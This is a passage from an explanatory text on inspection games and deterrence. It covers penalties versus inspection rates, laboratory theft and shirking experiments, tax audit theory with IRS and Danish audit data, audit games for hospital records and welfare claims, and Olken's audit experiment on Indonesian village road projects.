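Tsebelis's argument assumes that the inspector inspects less when violations fall. If the inspector has committed to a fixed rate, Becker's calculation applies instead. Suppose the road authority has committed to weighing 4% of trucks. With a penalty of 2,000, the company makes an average profit of 20 per overloaded truck. With a penalty of 3,000, it loses an average of 20, so the heavier penalty ends the overloading. If the authority had committed to weighing just over 5%, the penalty of 2,000 would already prevent overloading, but doubling it would let the authority halve its inspections.

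A fixed budget has the same effect as commitment. Suppose the authority can afford to weigh exactly 4% of trucks, and companies' gains from overloading are spread evenly between 0 and 200. With a penalty of 2,000, a violator expects to lose 80, so the 60% of companies that gain more than 80 overload their trucks. A penalty of 3,000 reduces this to 40%, and one of 4,000 to 20%. This is the smooth decline Becker had in mind. It lasts until the finance ministry notices that inspectors are finding fewer overloaded trucks and cuts the budget, which is a slower version of the reaction Tsebelis described.

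Differences among the companies do not change the result by themselves. If the gains are spread as before but the authority can choose its inspection rate freely, it is still indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting only when 10% of trucks are overloaded. The inspection rate must therefore make overloading worthwhile only for the top tenth of companies, those that gain more than 180. That rate is 9% with a penalty of 2,000 and 4.5% with a penalty of 4,000, and the same companies overload their trucks in both cases. Tsebelis (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Penalty and Crime*, both in a model where neither side has complete information about the other and in one with more than two strategies.

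Differences among inspectors do give penalties a very small effect. Suppose the companies are identical again, but the cost of an inspection is spread evenly from 10 to 30 across inspectors. Inspectors with low costs are willing to check even when violations are rare, and others join in as violations become more common. For 5% of inspectors to check, the violation rate must reach 5.5%. If the penalty doubles, only 2.5% of inspectors need to check, and the violation rate falls to 5.25%.

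Penalties matter much more if the inspector keeps them. If the road authority kept a fine of 1,900 in addition to preventing 200 of damage, each detection would be worth 2,100 to it, and the equilibrium rate of overloading would fall from 10% to about 1%. Raising the fine to 3,900 would roughly halve the rate again. The fine deters overloading because it makes inspections more profitable. Letting the inspector keep fines is probably the most practical exception to Tsebelis's claim, although an authority funded by fines has other temptations, such as reporting violations that did not happen.

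Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that the criticism of decision-theoretic policy analysis still held after the many commentaries on it, but that the claim about payoffs is true in some games and not in others. The exceptions above suggest that this is because whether a penalty deters depends on what the inspector is rewarded for and how freely the inspector can respond. A theorist has to find out both before applying the formula.

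### Theft in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction with 196 University of Leipzig students, who first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectees and half inspectors for 30 periods. In each period it formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points and costing the victim 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee and could pay 5 points to check for theft, earning 10 if the inspectee had stolen.

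So g was 5, k was 5 and r was 10. The penalty F was 6 points in 15 of the periods and 25 in the other 15. About half of the subjects started with the light penalty and the rest with the heavy one. In equilibrium, the theft rate is k/r = 50% under both penalties, while the inspection rate is 5/6 (83%) under the light penalty and 5/25 (20%) under the heavy one.

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports the rates in this experiment. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the averages for the 15 periods.

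| | Light penalty (F = 6) | Heavy penalty (F = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft, predicted** | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, light penalty first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, heavy penalty first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| **Inspection, predicted** | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, light penalty first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, heavy penalty first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The heavy penalty reduced inspections, as Tsebelis had argued, but it also reduced theft. In *Crime and Punishment*, an early presentation of the results, Rauhut (2006) estimated that theft fell by about 21 percentage points and inspection by about 15. According to the theory, theft should not have changed and inspection should have fallen by 63 points.

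Neither side chose the actions that would have earned it the most, given how the other behaved. In the group that began with the light penalty, inspectors checked about 52% of the time in those periods, so a theft earned 5 − 0.52 × 6, or nearly 2 points on average. Inspectees would have earned the most by stealing every time, but only about 60% stole. Under the heavy penalty, inspectors checked about 35% of the time and a theft lost almost 4 points on average, yet roughly 40% of inspectees still stole.

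The inspectors were less responsive than the inspectees. They checked too little under the light penalty and too much under the heavy one, and the inspectees partly adapted to this. The inspectors may have responded less because they had little at stake. They earned 2 cents per point, against 10 for the inspectees, so a successful inspection earned a net 10 cents and a wasted one cost 10 cents. Better-paid inspectors might have cut back further under the heavy penalty. Rauhut also found that people learned slowly in this game, so 15 periods may not have been enough for either side to settle into a stable pattern.

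Rauhut and Junker simulated players who learn from experience to see what could produce these rates. Each simulated player keeps a running average of what past opponents did and chooses the action with the higher payoff against that average. When the players make no errors, the rates fluctuate but average k/r and g/F. Having players learn instead of calculate is therefore not enough to make harsher penalties reduce cheating.

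Harsher penalties reduce theft in the simulation because the players make errors. When part of each decision is random, the inspection rate moves towards 50%. That is below the 83% needed to deter theft under the light penalty, so theft pays, but above the 20% needed under the heavy penalty, so theft does not pay. The simulation came close to the laboratory rates when each decision was about half calculated and half random. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their rationality is limited, which reverses the usual view that it works on rational offenders.

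The fit is suggestive, but they chose the level of noise to match the data, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they assume. The experiment's payoffs also make the explanation hard to test, because the predicted theft rate is 50%, the same rate people would produce by choosing at random. The explanation may not carry over to real inspections either, since a road authority that ought to weigh 5% of its trucks is unlikely to drift towards weighing half of them.

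The theory also predicts that increasing inspectors' rewards will reduce violations without changing how often they inspect, because a larger r lowers k/r but does not affect g/F. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 subjects in a similar game of theft and inspection. Higher rewards did reduce theft, but the inspectors also inspected more. In both experiments, changing one side's payoffs changed the other side's behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, but it also changed the first side's behaviour, which the theory rules out.

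### Fines, bonuses and long relationships

An inspector can also reward compliance, but in theory this increases violations if the inspector pays the bonus. Suppose the road authority pays 30 to every company it inspects and finds obeying the rule. Inspecting an honest company now costs 50 instead of 20, so the authority needs more violations to make inspections worthwhile, and the equilibrium rate of overloading rises from 10% to about 22%. A fine that goes to the inspector has the opposite effect, as above. The economist Daniele Nosenzo and three colleagues compared bonuses and fines in *Encouraging compliance* (2014) and found that fines deterred violations.

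Their next experiment instead kept the same two people together throughout and let the inspector decide after each round whether to punish or reward. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) paired 178 subjects at the University of Nottingham as employers and workers for at least 70 rounds. A worker who shirked saved 15 points but lost a wage of 20 if the employer inspected. An inspection cost the employer 15 points but saved the wage if the worker had shirked. In a single round, the equilibrium rates of inspection and shirking are both 15/20, or 75%.

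In four of the five versions, employers could also spend up to 5 points to change the worker's payoff by three times the amount spent. Some employers could only punish and some could only reward. In a single round, a selfish employer would never spend those points, so the predicted rates stay at 75%.

| What the employer could do | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect only | 70% | 46% |
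| Punish after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Punish with or without an inspection | 55% | 29% |
| Reward with or without an inspection | 32% | 15% |

Even without punishments or rewards, workers shirked much less than 75% of the time. Long relationships may explain part of this. Bianco and co-authors objected in 1990 that the two sides in an inspection game might make a deal, and Nosenzo and colleagues show how such a deal could last. The employer never inspects, and the worker shirks only once every set number of rounds. If either side breaks the pattern, they return permanently to the one-round equilibrium, which is worse for both. A company that deals with the same regulator for years could reach a similar understanding, but a driver passing a speed camera could not.

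Giving employers the option to punish reduced shirking from 46% to 29%, but actually punishing workers seems to have had little effect. When employers could punish only after an inspection, workers caught shirking shirked again in the next round 50% of the time if the employer let them off and 48% of the time if the employer punished them as severely as possible. Perhaps the threat of punishment kept most workers from shirking, and those who shirked anyway were people it didn't affect.

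Rewards worked best when the employer could give them without first paying for an inspection. Shirking then fell to 15%, and the two sides shared the gains, whereas with punishments only the employer gained. Employers in this experiment could tell from their payoffs whether the worker had shirked, even without inspecting. A tax office or road authority that does not inspect usually cannot tell whether someone cheated, so the result for rewards without inspection probably does not apply to them.

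### A visible penalty and a hidden inspection rate

In these experiments, people could learn the inspection rate from experience. Real offenders often know the penalty because it is written in the law, but they don't know how often anyone checks. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran a preregistered experiment on what people infer from the penalty alone. They recruited 675 subjects online, who played once in groups of three.

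One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another member chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, and paid more for a higher one. Anyone caught taking the points had to return them and pay a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. In the notation of the truck example, g is 1,500 and F is 1,500 plus the sanction. A purely selfish person should therefore take the points unless the probability of detection exceeds 94%, 68%, 54% or 44%, respectively.

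The potential taker saw the sanction but not the probability of detection, and could earn 2,000 points by guessing that probability correctly. In some groups the third member set the sanction, in others the person who controlled detection set it, and in the rest the computer drew it at random.

When a person had set the sanction, inspectors tended to choose a higher probability of detection if the sanction was higher, the opposite of what Tsebelis predicted. This relationship disappeared when the computer had drawn the sanction. The experiment does not refute the equilibrium argument, however, because inspectors earned nothing from detecting a theft (r was zero), so a selfish inspector would always choose the cheapest option. Those who paid for more detection must have had other motives, such as protecting the donation or seeing a thief punished, and a heavy sanction chosen by a person may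 have strengthened those motives.

The potential takers did not notice the connection. Their average guess differed by no more than about 5 percentage points between the lowest and the highest sanction in any of the three arrangements. Individually, about 34% expected more detection at higher sanctions, 33% expected less, and the rest saw no clear relationship.

Higher sanctions still reduced taking. In groups where the third member set the sanction, Friehe and colleagues' estimates imply that about 74% of people who expected little detection took the money at a sanction of 100, 48% at 700 and 32% at 1,300. The estimate for the highest sanction, 1,900, is about 39%, but it is too imprecise to show whether 1,900 deterred more or less than 1,300. On average, then, people reasoned as Becker assumed, taking the chance of detection as given and responding to the size of the penalty.

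Participants played the game only once, so they could not discover a mistake. If a real inspectorate halved its checks after fines rose, offenders would gradually learn that they were being caught less often. Penalties might therefore deter well at first and less well later, but an hour-long experiment cannot show this.

Even Becker's simpler prediction has failed in some laboratory tests. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) let subjects steal from another participant and varied the probability and severity of punishment. Groups that faced stronger incentives not to steal stole more, except when those incentives were very strong. Only the selfish subjects behaved as Becker predicted. One possible explanation is that a mild penalty made other subjects think of theft as something with a price.

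### Cycles that end by chance

In very large populations, Ishikawa and Fontanari's imitation model, described earlier, cycles around the equilibrium forever. A harsher penalty can widen the swings in violations but cannot change their average. Over each full cycle, the inspection rate returns to its starting value, so the periods when inspecting is worthwhile must exactly balance those when it is not, which requires violations to average k/r. With a very large F, violations almost disappear at one point in the cycle and reach nearly 100% at another.

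Chance matters when the populations are finite. In the simulations, 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors meet at random and sometimes copy a peer who has just done better, but they never try an action that no peer is using. If the last violator happens to switch to compliance, violations never return because there is no violator left to copy. Inspections likewise never resume if the last active inspector stops inspecting. Eventually one of these events happens and the cycle ends.

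The size of the penalty affects which strategy is likely to disappear by chance first. With a very heavy penalty, the cycle passes close to zero violations, so a small random fluctuation eliminates the last violators. With a penalty only slightly larger than g, the cycle passes close to the point where every inspector inspects. If the last inactive inspector then disappears, inspection becomes permanent and violations die out, because being caught every time is still worse than complying. Inspection is most likely to die out first at intermediate penalties, leaving everyone to violate, probably because the inspection rate falls close to zero while there are still plenty of violators.

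When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the initial rate of violations and no longer on the penalty. If that rate is below k/r, inspectors gain too little from inspecting, so they soon stop, and violations then spread to everyone. If it is above k/r, all the inspectors start inspecting and violations disappear.

The averages and the cycles are mathematical results, but the harm done by intermediate penalties appears in simulations (100,000 for each setting) and depends partly on how the model turns payoffs into behaviour. The chance of copying a more successful peer is the difference in payoffs divided by the largest difference possible for any citizen or inspector. With g = 5, k = 1 and r = 4, which are among the simulated values, an inactive inspector has a 60% chance (3/5) of copying a colleague who has just caught someone if the penalty is 10, but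 only about a 1.5% chance (3/195) if it is 200.

The inspectors' payoffs are the same in both cases, so real inspectors would have no obvious reason to react forty times more slowly because someone else's fine had gone up. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that heavy penalties depend on this slowness to succeed. When they made g/F small by reducing the gain and kept the penalty at 10, crime often persisted.

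The permanent disappearance of violations also results from the model's assumptions. Ishikawa and Fontanari note that violators can invade a population with no violators and no active inspectors. One person who tried cheating out of curiosity would restart the cycle. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, random decisions keep every action in use, and they dampen the swings but don't end them.

The finite-population study had no human subjects, and the laboratory results give little support to its case for light penalties. In Rauhut's experiment, theft was more common under the light penalty, where the gain from theft was 83% of the penalty (g/F). In the Red Cross experiment, people took the money most often under the lowest sanction, where g/F was 94%. But Ishikawa and Fontanari describe the process by which light penalties eliminate crime as exceedingly slow, so these experiments were too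 short to test it fairly. That slowness would also be a problem for any government that relied on the process.

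## Tax returns: a cheap screen followed by a random audit

Unlike the road authority, which knew nothing about a truck before weighing it, a tax authority can read a taxpayer's return before deciding whether to audit. Reading the return takes almost no work, at least for a computer, while an audit may take an official several days. The authority can therefore make the chance of an audit depend on what the taxpayer has reported, although a taxpayer who knows this may adjust the report.

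### Costly state verification

Economists call this problem *costly state verification*. One party knows a fact, such as an income or a company's profit, and reports it to another, who can learn the truth only by paying for a check. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, trace the literature to Townsend (1979), whose model economists often use to explain loans. Suppose an investor finances a business but has to pay accountants to find out what it earned. If the investor must decide in advance which reports to check, and then check all of those, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The owner pays a fixed sum and keeps the rest without a check. If the owner reports too little profit to pay that sum, the investor has the accountants check and takes whatever profit they find.

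Owners who can pay gain nothing by understating their profit, because they would either owe the same sum or be sure to be checked. But always checking in those cases is expensive, and Townsend noticed that an investor could sometimes do better by checking at random.

A town with two income levels shows why. Of its 1,000 taxpayers, 400 have high incomes and owe 15,000 each, and 600 have low incomes and owe 5,000 each. The authority knows these totals but not who belongs to which group. A high earner who files a low return saves g = 10,000 if nobody checks it. An audit costs k = 2,500 and always reveals the true income. A high earner caught lying pays the missing 10,000 and a fine of 15,000, so F = 25,000.

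Nobody gains by overstating their income, so the authority does not need to audit high returns. For low returns, the deterrent rate g/F is 10,000/25,000, or 40%. An authority that commits to a rate slightly above this receives 600 low returns, all of them true, and audits about 240 at a cost of 600,000. Auditing all 600 would cost 1.5 million and bring in no more tax.

Random audits are cheaper here only because F is larger than g. If the law let the authority recover the unpaid tax but not impose a fine, F would equal g and any audit rate below 100% would leave lying profitable. Ben-Porath and colleagues study a similar case, in which a funder has one grant to award and can punish exaggeration only by refusing the grant. The funder's best scheme is to name a favoured applicant, who gets the grant unchecked unless a rival reports a value above a set threshold. If a rival does, the funder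 always checks the applicant with the highest reported value minus the cost of checking.

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the best random audit scheme for an authority that cannot take more from taxpayers than they own. Under this scheme, the probability of an audit falls as reported income rises, and people who report the highest income are never audited. The authority also pays a bonus to people it audits and finds honest. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, also arrived at random audits and bonuses, in a model where taxpayers dislike risk.

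The bonus works by making the low return less attractive to a liar. Suppose the town raises the tax on low returns by 1,000 and gives the money back as bonuses to the honest people it audits. A high earner now saves only 9,000 by lying. If a caught liar still ends up 15,000 worse off than an honest high earner, F is 24,000 and the necessary audit rate falls to 37.5%, or 225 audits. Each audited honest low earner receives about 2,667, which makes up for the extra 1,000 on average. Low earners who aren't audited would probably be hard to persuade, because they would pay more tax and get nothing back.

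### An authority that reads the returns and then decides

The authority finds no cheating in the town's 240 audits, so it would be tempted to skip them, as in the truck example. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) assumes that the authority cannot commit to audits in advance and audits a return only if it expects the audit to bring in at least what it costs.

Suppose an audit recovers r = 10,000 in tax from a liar, and the fines go to another part of the government. The authority is willing to audit some low returns and not others only if an audit breaks even on average, so the share of low returns that are false must be k/r, or 25%. The 600 low earners all file true low returns, so 200 of the 400 high earners must file false ones to bring the share to 25% of 800. The authority audits 40% of the 800, because that rate leaves high earners indifferent between lying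 and telling the truth. It catches 80 of the liars and misses 120.

| Policy in the town of 1,000 taxpayers | Audits | High earners who lie | Cost of audits plus lost tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to auditing every low return | 600 | 0 | 1,500,000 |
| Commit to a lottery among all returns | just over 400 | 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| Commit to a lottery among low returns | just over 240 | 0 | about 600,000 |
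| Decide after reading the returns | 320 | 200 | 2,000,000 |

The authority does worst when it cannot commit to an audit rule, even though it then audits only when it expects to break even. Committing to audit every low return would be wasteful, but still better. If the authority counted fines as income, r would be 25,000, only 10% of low returns would be false, and about 67 high earners would lie instead of 200.

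In the truck example, k/r was the share of all trucks that the company overloaded. Here it is the share of low returns that are false, so the number of liars also depends on how many people honestly file low returns. If the town had 300 low earners, there would be only 100 liars.

Graetz and co-authors also allowed for people who would never cheat. Suppose 100 of the 400 high earners are like this. The authority still audits only if at least a quarter of low returns are false, so 200 of the other 300 lie and the town is no better off. Cheating falls only when fewer than 200 high earners are willing to lie. With 150, all of them lie, but an audit then recovers only 2,000 on average, less than it costs, so the authority stops auditing. If auditors really respond this closely to what they expect to find, a campaign for honest tax returns could have no visible effect for a long time.

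### Actual audit rates

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits far less than 40% of returns. It closed 497,621 audits of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. It processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns that year (IRS, 2026). Big Ideas for Small Business, a website that summarised the agency's annual data, gives an audit rate of 0.36% for individual returns from the tax years 2015 to 2023.

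If 0.36% were a cheat's total risk of detection, the formula y = g/F would require F to be about 278 times the tax saved. So either most taxpayers are honest for other reasons, or audits are only a small part of the risk.

The audit rate also rises with income. For the tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.9% of individuals with incomes of $1 million to $5 million, 3.9% of those with $5 million to $10 million and 6.6% of those with $10 million or more. These rates are compatible with Border and Sobel's result that low reports attract the audits, because their model compares people whom the authority cannot tell apart before it reads their returns. A reported income of $30,000 would be suspicious from a surgeon but not from a school cleaner. The IRS also has a reason to audit millionaires more often whatever they report, since a millionaire who hides a tenth of their income saves much more tax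 than a lower earner who does the same.

The IRS does not firmly commit to these rates. It began fiscal 2024 with extra money and an explicit strategy of focusing on high incomes and complex returns. It started about 58,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 that year and about 43,000 the next, according to Treasury inspector general figures reported by the tax website Taxgirl (2026). A taxpayer deciding in 2024 how much to declare could not be sure how the agency would treat the return.

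Most of the IRS's checking is much cheaper than an audit. Employers and other payers send the IRS records of what they paid, and a computer compares these with tax returns. In fiscal 2025, the IRS closed 987,460 cases in which the two did not match and assessed an extra $5.9 billion, about $6,000 per case. Audits led to $26.8 billion in recommended extra tax, about $54,000 each, although this average includes audits of large companies and the IRS may not collect the full amount. The IRS chooses returns for audit by several methods, including computerised screening and random sampling.

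### Random audits and threat letters in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much difference the payers' records make. They took a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers and had a randomly chosen half thoroughly audited, without warning, on their 2007 returns. The other half were not audited. Because the selection was random, the audits measured evasion among ordinary taxpayers, not just among those whose returns looked suspicious.

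The table uses figures from *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), in which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, summarises the working paper.

| | Income that a third party also reports | Income that only the taxpayer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all income | about 95% | about 5% |
| Share of that income evaded | 0.2–0.9% | about 37% |
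| Share of all detected evasion | 13% | 87% |

Per krone, then, self-reported income produced over a hundred times as much detected evasion as income that an employer or bank had also reported. This largely explains why so few audits are enough. For wages, the computer checks every return and almost always detects a missing sum, so in the notation of the truck example both y and d are close to 1. An audit rate well below 1% describes the risk only for income that no employer or bank reports.

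Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes mostly pay because they are unable to cheat, not because they are unwilling. The evidence supports this for wages but is less clear for self-reported income, since taxpayers declared well over half of it even though nobody else had reported it. Some may have been honest, and others may have overestimated the chance of an audit. The true rate of evasion was probably higher than 37%, because even a thorough auditor can miss cash payments.

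The second part of the experiment tested deterrence. In 2008, the researchers randomly divided people from both groups into three smaller groups. One group received no letter, and the other two received letters announcing either a 50% chance of an audit or a certain audit. Unlike the participants in the Red Cross experiment, people who received a letter knew the probability of an audit.

Taxpayers who received the letters declared more self-reported income, as did people audited the year before. Neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was almost nothing left to correct. This is good evidence that people respond to the risk of an audit when an audit could reveal something new. But an authority can't use it to estimate the gain from raising its audit rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, because the audit probabilities in the letters were higher than any authority could afford to apply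 to everyone.

The audits also showed that a plausible warning sign can be misleading. Many Danes reported incomes right at the point where the marginal tax rate jumped from 49% to 62%, which might lead an official to suspect them of hiding income above it. The audits found that the vast majority of these people had evaded nothing. They had presumably worked less or legally reduced their taxable income.

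### Many flags and few auditors

A computer can flag far more suspicious cases than officials can investigate. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patients' electronic records about 1.8 million times on a working day, triggering more than 30,000 alerts. Most of these come from ordinary work, but a few may come from employees reading the files of neighbours or celebrities. The privacy officials can look at only a small fraction of the alerts.

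Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model a simpler version of the hospital's problem. The hospital can audit one of several records, announces the probability of auditing each one and sets the level of punishment. An employee then chooses which record, if any, to read without permission. Suppose there are three records, worth 90, 60 and 10 to a snooper, who loses F = 100 if caught. A hospital that wants to minimize the snooper's expected gain should audit the record worth 90 with probability 65% and the one worth 60 with probability 35%. The snooper can then expect 25 from either. The third record needs no audits because it is worth only 10. Blocki and colleagues prove that, under the best policy, the hospital generally either makes a record exactly as attractive as the snooper's best choice or never audits it.

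To remove the temptation entirely, the hospital would need audit probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%, which add up to 1.6 audits. It has only one, but that would be just enough if it raised F to 160. In the model, however, severe punishment also frightens staff, who then work less well. The hospital has to weigh that harm against the snooping, and the paper gives an efficient method of finding a nearly optimal combination of punishment and audit probabilities.

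Yan and colleagues start from the alerts, letting officials randomise the order in which they check the different types and limit the time they spend on each. If officials always ranked the types by seriousness and worked down the list until time ran out, an employee who knew the ranking could commit the kind of violation they never reach. Suppose there are 100 alerts of each of two types and the officials can check 100 in total. Violations of the second type are safe if the officials always begin with the first, but a violator of either type faces a 50% risk if they toss a coin to decide where to begin. Calculating the ideal policy exactly is impractical for large problems, so Yan and colleagues developed an approximate method. In tests on six weeks of Vanderbilt's logs and on 1,000 credit card applications, it did better than methods that ignored how violators would react.

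Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, return to reports that people write themselves. Their main example is a welfare office, so people gain by claiming too much and the office audits high claims. Suppose the benefit is 300, 600 or 1,000 a month, and someone caught claiming too much loses twice the sum claimed. Anyone can get 300 honestly. To stop all lying, the office must make every false claim worth less than 300 on average, so it must audit claims for 600 at a rate just above (600 − 300)/1,200 = 25%, and claims for 1,000 at a rate just above (1,000 − 300)/2,000 = 35%.

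The office can save money by tolerating some lies. If it audits just over 20% of claims for 1,000 and almost no claims for 600, people entitled to 600 or 1,000 remain honest and everyone entitled to 300 overclaims. Das and colleagues prove that there is always some level of entitlement below which people lie and above which they are honest. An algorithm therefore has to compare only a number of policies roughly equal to the square of the number of benefit levels. If the office does not know how many people are entitled to each benefit, it can learn from experience which of these policies works best. Higher penalties never do harm in this model because the office has committed to its audit rates.

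Das and colleagues assume that when several equilibria are possible, claimants settle on the one that is worst for the office. Under this assumption, a small error in setting the audit rate can greatly reduce the office's payoff. In their example with two benefit levels, claimants do better by being honest once the audit rate exceeds 25%, and just above that rate the office's payoff is 1.875 per claimant. At exactly 25%, claimants do equally well by lying or being honest, so everyone might lie, and the payoff could be as low as 0.25.

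A fixed number of auditors creates another danger, because widespread lying can be an equilibrium as well as honesty. Suppose the tax authority in the two-income town can carry out 300 audits. If everyone is honest, it can audit half of the 600 low returns, and a high earner would do worse by lying. But if all 400 high earners lie, the 300 audits must cover 1,000 low returns. The risk of an audit then falls to 30%, below the 40% needed for deterrence, so each high earner does better by lying.

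Das and colleagues show that mass lying remains an equilibrium unless the authority can audit more than a share g/F of the population, in the notation of the truck example. In the town, the authority therefore needs the capacity for more than 400 audits, although it has to carry out only about 240 as long as everyone is honest. The unused capacity still deters a wave of cheating, but a finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut it first.

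### False alarms and the human reviewer

Whether better computer screening can make up for a shortage of auditors depends largely on how many honest people it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tax returns are false, and officials can review 290, which they choose at random from the flagged returns.

| Screen | False returns flagged | Honest returns flagged | Total flags | Chance that an official reviews a false return |
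|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (lottery among all returns) | – | – | – | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 1,160 | 22.5% |
| More sensitive | 98% | 30% | 3,136 | 9% |
| More precise | 80% | 2% | 356 | 65% |

The more sensitive screen flags almost every false return, but officials then spend most of their time reviewing honest people, so a cheat is less than half as likely to be reviewed as under the ordinary screen. The more precise screen misses a fifth of the false returns but still makes cheating much riskier. If it takes a 40% risk to deter cheating, as in the town, the more precise screen is the only one of the four that works.

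*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds the same kind of congestion in a model of a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a firm. When the regulator catches and fines the firm, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. For example, an online shop might replace a forbidden pricing program with a slightly different one that has the same effect on prices. Depending on the costs, the firm either never does harm, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

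If the regulator invests enough in AI, a firm that would have kept redesigning stops once the regulator has recognised the harm. Below that threshold, extra monitoring may increase the regulator's workload without reducing total harm, because the regulator catches each new version sooner but the firm still finds it worthwhile to make another. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. When officials have to review every flagged case and have no spare time, the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

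This is a theoretical result, and Jin and colleagues' threshold depends on sanctions being limited, because a large enough fine would make even the first violation unprofitable. But a regulator could plausibly do what the model predicts and buy an impressive detection system, report a record number of cases and achieve very little.

### Flags or a lottery

In the two-income town, a lottery among all returns needed about 400 audits to deter cheating, while a lottery among low returns needed about 240. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, similarly compared auditing everyone with the same probability with auditing everyone who reports less than a cutoff, and found that the cutoff does at least as well. In the example with 10,000 returns, even the overloaded sensitive screen gave a cheat three times the risk that a blind lottery did.

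These comparisons assume that a cheat cannot avoid the flag. A cutoff is easy to avoid once people know where it is, because they can report an income just above it. If officials always review the 290 most suspicious returns, a cheat who can estimate the score can also avoid review by ranking just below them. Drawing cases at random from a larger flagged group, with a higher chance of review for more suspicious returns, makes review harder to avoid, but it does not help against a cheat who has learned to avoid being flagged at all.

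Only a lottery that includes unflagged returns can reach that person, but the risk it creates is small. Suppose the authority with the ordinary screen sets aside 50 of its 290 reviews for the 8,840 unflagged returns. A cheat who avoids the flags then faces a risk of about 0.6%, which will deter hardly anyone unless the penalty is enormous. The change also lowers the risk for a cheat who files an ordinary false return from 22.5% to under 19%.

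The better argument for those 50 reviews is that they can show the authority what its screen misses. If officials check only flagged returns, they have no way to discover a new kind of evasion that raises no flags. The Danish researchers could estimate how much income people failed to declare when they had to report it themselves only because they had chosen people at random. An authority can use the same kind of sample to correct its screen, though 50 reviews a year would reveal only fairly common forms of evasion.

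The need for information may also help an authority that cannot commit. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) models an inspector in a changing environment who collects data only by inspecting. An inspector who considers only the immediate return on each inspection gains nothing from past data. One who looks further ahead has a reason to keep inspecting even when an inspection is unlikely to catch anyone, because the result will guide later decisions. Potential violators know this, so the equilibrium rate of violations is strictly lower.

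## Audit lotteries in Brazil and audited road projects in Indonesia

A tax office can check most wages against an employer's records, but a government that pays a village to build a road can check little except the village's own accounts unless it sends someone to inspect the road. The risk of an audit should therefore matter a great deal to the people who spend the money. Researchers in Indonesia and Brazil tested this by comparing places where the risk was high or low by chance.

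*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages on Java, each about to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel so that people could use it in the rainy season. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its normal annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by having a supplier put more rock on the receipt than was delivered, or by billing the programme for work that neighbours had done for free.

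Such a project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. A computer picked 283 of the villages at random, and villagers there learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The agency confirmed this by letter. During construction, it also audited one village in each selected subdistrict to show that the threat was real. The auditors were to present their findings at an open village meeting.

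### Measuring the missing money

Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Once the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug ten 40 cm square holes at random points in each one and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. These measurements, together with the road's length and width, showed roughly how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about local prices, and asked workers what they had earned and which tasks they had done unpaid. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had really cost. Nobody had told the villagers that the engineers were coming, so they had no reason to prepare.

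Some material disappears without theft, for example when sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, the team built four 60-metre test roads, measured exactly what went into them, and later checked how much of it the engineers could find with their method. Olken then took the difference between the natural logarithms of the reported and the estimated cost, which is roughly the percentage missing. A village that reported spending 100 but really spent 80 has a gap of ln(100/80) = 0.22, or 22%.

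In villages with the normal audit risk, 27.7% of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points, a fall of nearly a third, is narrowly short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. In one alternative calculation, it shrinks to 4.8 points and could be due to chance. When Olken includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the fall is about 9 points and statistically significant in every version of the calculation.

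Theft did not differ significantly between villages that the agency had already audited during construction and those still waiting for their audit. So theft probably fell because people expected an audit, not because of anything the auditors did when they arrived.

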